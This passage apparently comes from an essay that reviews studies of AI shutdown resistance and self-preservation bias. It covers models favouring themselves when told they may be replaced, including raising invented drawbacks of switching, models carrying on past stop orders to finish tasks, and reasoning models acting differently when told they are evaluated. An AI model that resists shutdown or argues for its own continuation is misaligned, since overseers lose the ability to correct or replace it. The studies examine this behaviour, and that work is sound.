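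Another critic accepted that clear instructions worked but did not find the result reassuring. He thought the models had inferred that shutdown would prevent them from finishing and had merely given more weight to an explicit order. Like the coffee robot that stops because it would lose more by defying its owner than it would gain from the coffee, such a system might carry on once the task mattered enough. The author replied that if a model resists only for the sake of a goal in its current instructions, its user can add a rule that shutdown comes first, but that such a rule may not help if the model carries a goal of its own from one conversation to the next.

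The critic seems right that an assigned goal gives a system as much reason to stay on as a goal of its own, for as long as it has that goal. But the author also seems right that resisting shutdown to finish an assigned task is not evidence that a model wants to survive. Thorstad adds that one of the thirteen models accounted for most of the resistance that remained under clearer instructions, and that the test involved a single task in which continuing would have done no serious harm.

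The ambiguity reply also doesn't settle why a model accepts shutdown. A clear rule that shutdown comes first might work because the model takes it into account when deciding what its user wants, or because training has made such sentences powerful cues. Resistance would disappear in both cases, so its disappearance wouldn't show which explanation is right.

### When the system facing replacement gives the advice

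If a model did value its own survival, its judgement should shift when it is the one that might be replaced. Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*. They wrote 1,000 scenarios in which a company must decide whether to replace one AI system with another that scores better on average, by up to five percentage points. They gave each scenario to a model twice with the same scores, telling it once that it was the system in use and once that it was the proposed replacement.

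A model may reasonably think that a small improvement isn't worth switching for, but it should think so whether it is playing the old system or the newcomer. The researchers counted how often a model recommended keeping the old system when it played that system, but switching when it played the newcomer. Thirteen of the 23 models did this in more than 40 per cent of scenarios, compared with 25 per cent for a model answering at random. The rates ranged from 3.5 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7 per cent for a version of xAI's Grok 4.

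The inconsistency was greatest when the new system was only slightly better. Models playing the old system raised drawbacks of replacement that were not in the scenario, such as the difficulty of integrating a new system, but dismissed the same drawbacks when playing the new one.

The researchers had models judge some of the scenarios as outsiders. In the models with the highest rates, the advice that departed from the outsider's verdict came mainly from the old system. If the models had only been arguing for whichever side they were given, the bias should have appeared equally on both sides. Even so, an AI system told that it is about to be replaced may be imitating how people talk in that position, without any preference about what happens to it.

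Telling models to accept replacement only partly worked. In one Qwen model, the rate fell from 76.6 to 32.1 per cent. Migliarini and colleagues interpret the remainder as a sign of a robust drive that competes with instructions. That seems too strong, because random answers would give a rate not far below this.

A model could get a low rate through either kind of acceptance, by weighing the evidence the same way in both roles or by giving way whatever the evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had a low rate, accepted replacement in 90 per cent of scenarios when it played the old system but recommended the switch in only 70 per cent when it played the newcomer, so it leaned against whichever system it was supposed to be.

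When the researchers replaced the invented scores with published ones and used the models' real names, Sonnet agreed to be replaced by nearly every rival, including some with lower scores. They suspect that its safety training over-corrected. In the invented scenarios, though, its choices followed the size of the improvement much more closely than did the choices of the five other models in the same analysis. Sonnet seems to have taken some account of the evidence while also being generally inclined to accept replacement.

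### How reasoning affects the choice

Rand claimed that stopping to think makes people less willing to help. The experiment can be run directly on AI models, because developers can make a model write out its reasoning before it answers. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) borrows its title and main test from the 2012 study by Rand, Greene and Nowak. Each model had 100 points, which it could keep or put into a common pot.

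OpenAI's GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 trials. When Li and Shirado made it work through five or six steps of reasoning first, the rate dropped by about 60 per cent. With 15 steps, it contributed in only a third of trials. They also compared ordinary models with reasoning models from the same companies.

| Company | Contributed, ordinary model | Contributed, reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (GPT-4o and o1) | 96 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
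| Google (Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash Thinking) | 100 of 100 | 2 of 100 |
| DeepSeek (V3 and R1) | 23 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Anthropic (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning off and on) | 99 of 100 | 93 of 100 |

These effects are far larger than any in the human experiments, where 21 laboratories found no average effect of hurrying people. However, the companies' reasoning models differ from their ordinary ones in more than the reasoning step, and the only row that compares the same model with reasoning off and on shows the smallest change relative to its starting value. GPT-4o's steps were not neutral either, since the last one in Li and Shirado's example was to consider uncertainty and "ensure self-interest". The points were worth nothing to any of the models. Li and Shirado suggest that training with human feedback makes a model's first answer generous, while reasoning methods partly come from programs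 built to win games such as poker.

By contrast, reasoning made models more willing to accept replacement. Migliarini and colleagues ran the role-swap test on models with different amounts of reasoning. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b gave self-favouring answers 69.8 per cent of the time at the low reasoning setting and 37.9 per cent at the high one. For the small model Qwen3-8B, the rate was 85.6 per cent with reasoning off and 41.6 per cent with it on. GPT-5.2 reasons before answering but still had a rate of 61.3 per cent. The models that reasoned may also have been better at noticing a test. Telling one reasoning model that it was under evaluation cut its rate from 33.2 to 19.7 per cent, while the rate for the version without reasoning hardly changed.

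In both cases, reasoning seems to move a model towards whatever the figures support, so the two results conflict less than they appear to. In the game, the figures show that a player earns more by keeping the points, and in the role-swap test they show that the newcomer is better. If the same holds for shutdown, the effect of reasoning would depend on the information the model had to calculate with, and reasoning about a half-finished task could lead it to carry on.

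Neither study tested whether more reasoning changes how a model responds to an order to stop. Recommending one's own replacement is advice, whereas following an order to stop cuts a task short. Biyani and colleagues requested only medium reasoning on the two benchmarks. They could run the same replays with reasoning off, low and high. If stopping is a trained response to the operator's request, it should hardly change across these settings, but if it depends on weighing the task, it should change as the model reasons more.

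### A trained response or a weighed decision

The most compliant models behave much as they would if compliance were a trained response. When verification was available, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to comply at most 0.8 per cent of the time for any of the six requests in any of the three settings, and Fable 5 at most 0.2 per cent. Their compliance hardly varied with what the request said about the task, the budget or an emergency elsewhere. Anthropic asks for this consistency in its published rules, but the tests cannot show that the rules produced it.

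The failures to stop look more goal-directed than the stops. Kimi K3 carried on when there was still a task to finish and stopped when the task was cancelled, and some replies openly put the unfinished work first. A system can therefore have a trained tendency to stop and an assigned goal that sometimes overcomes it, much as habit and calculation pull a person on the ice in different directions in Crockett's theory.

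This is weak support for the trained response, because a system that weighed outcomes would also stop almost every time if it cared far more about obeying its operator than about fixing a software bug. Every task in the replays was about that minor. Replaying a more valuable task, such as transferring a hospital's records, would help to separate the two explanations. If the model finished the transfer before stopping, many people would approve, but its operator would have learned that its earlier obedience depended on the low stakes.
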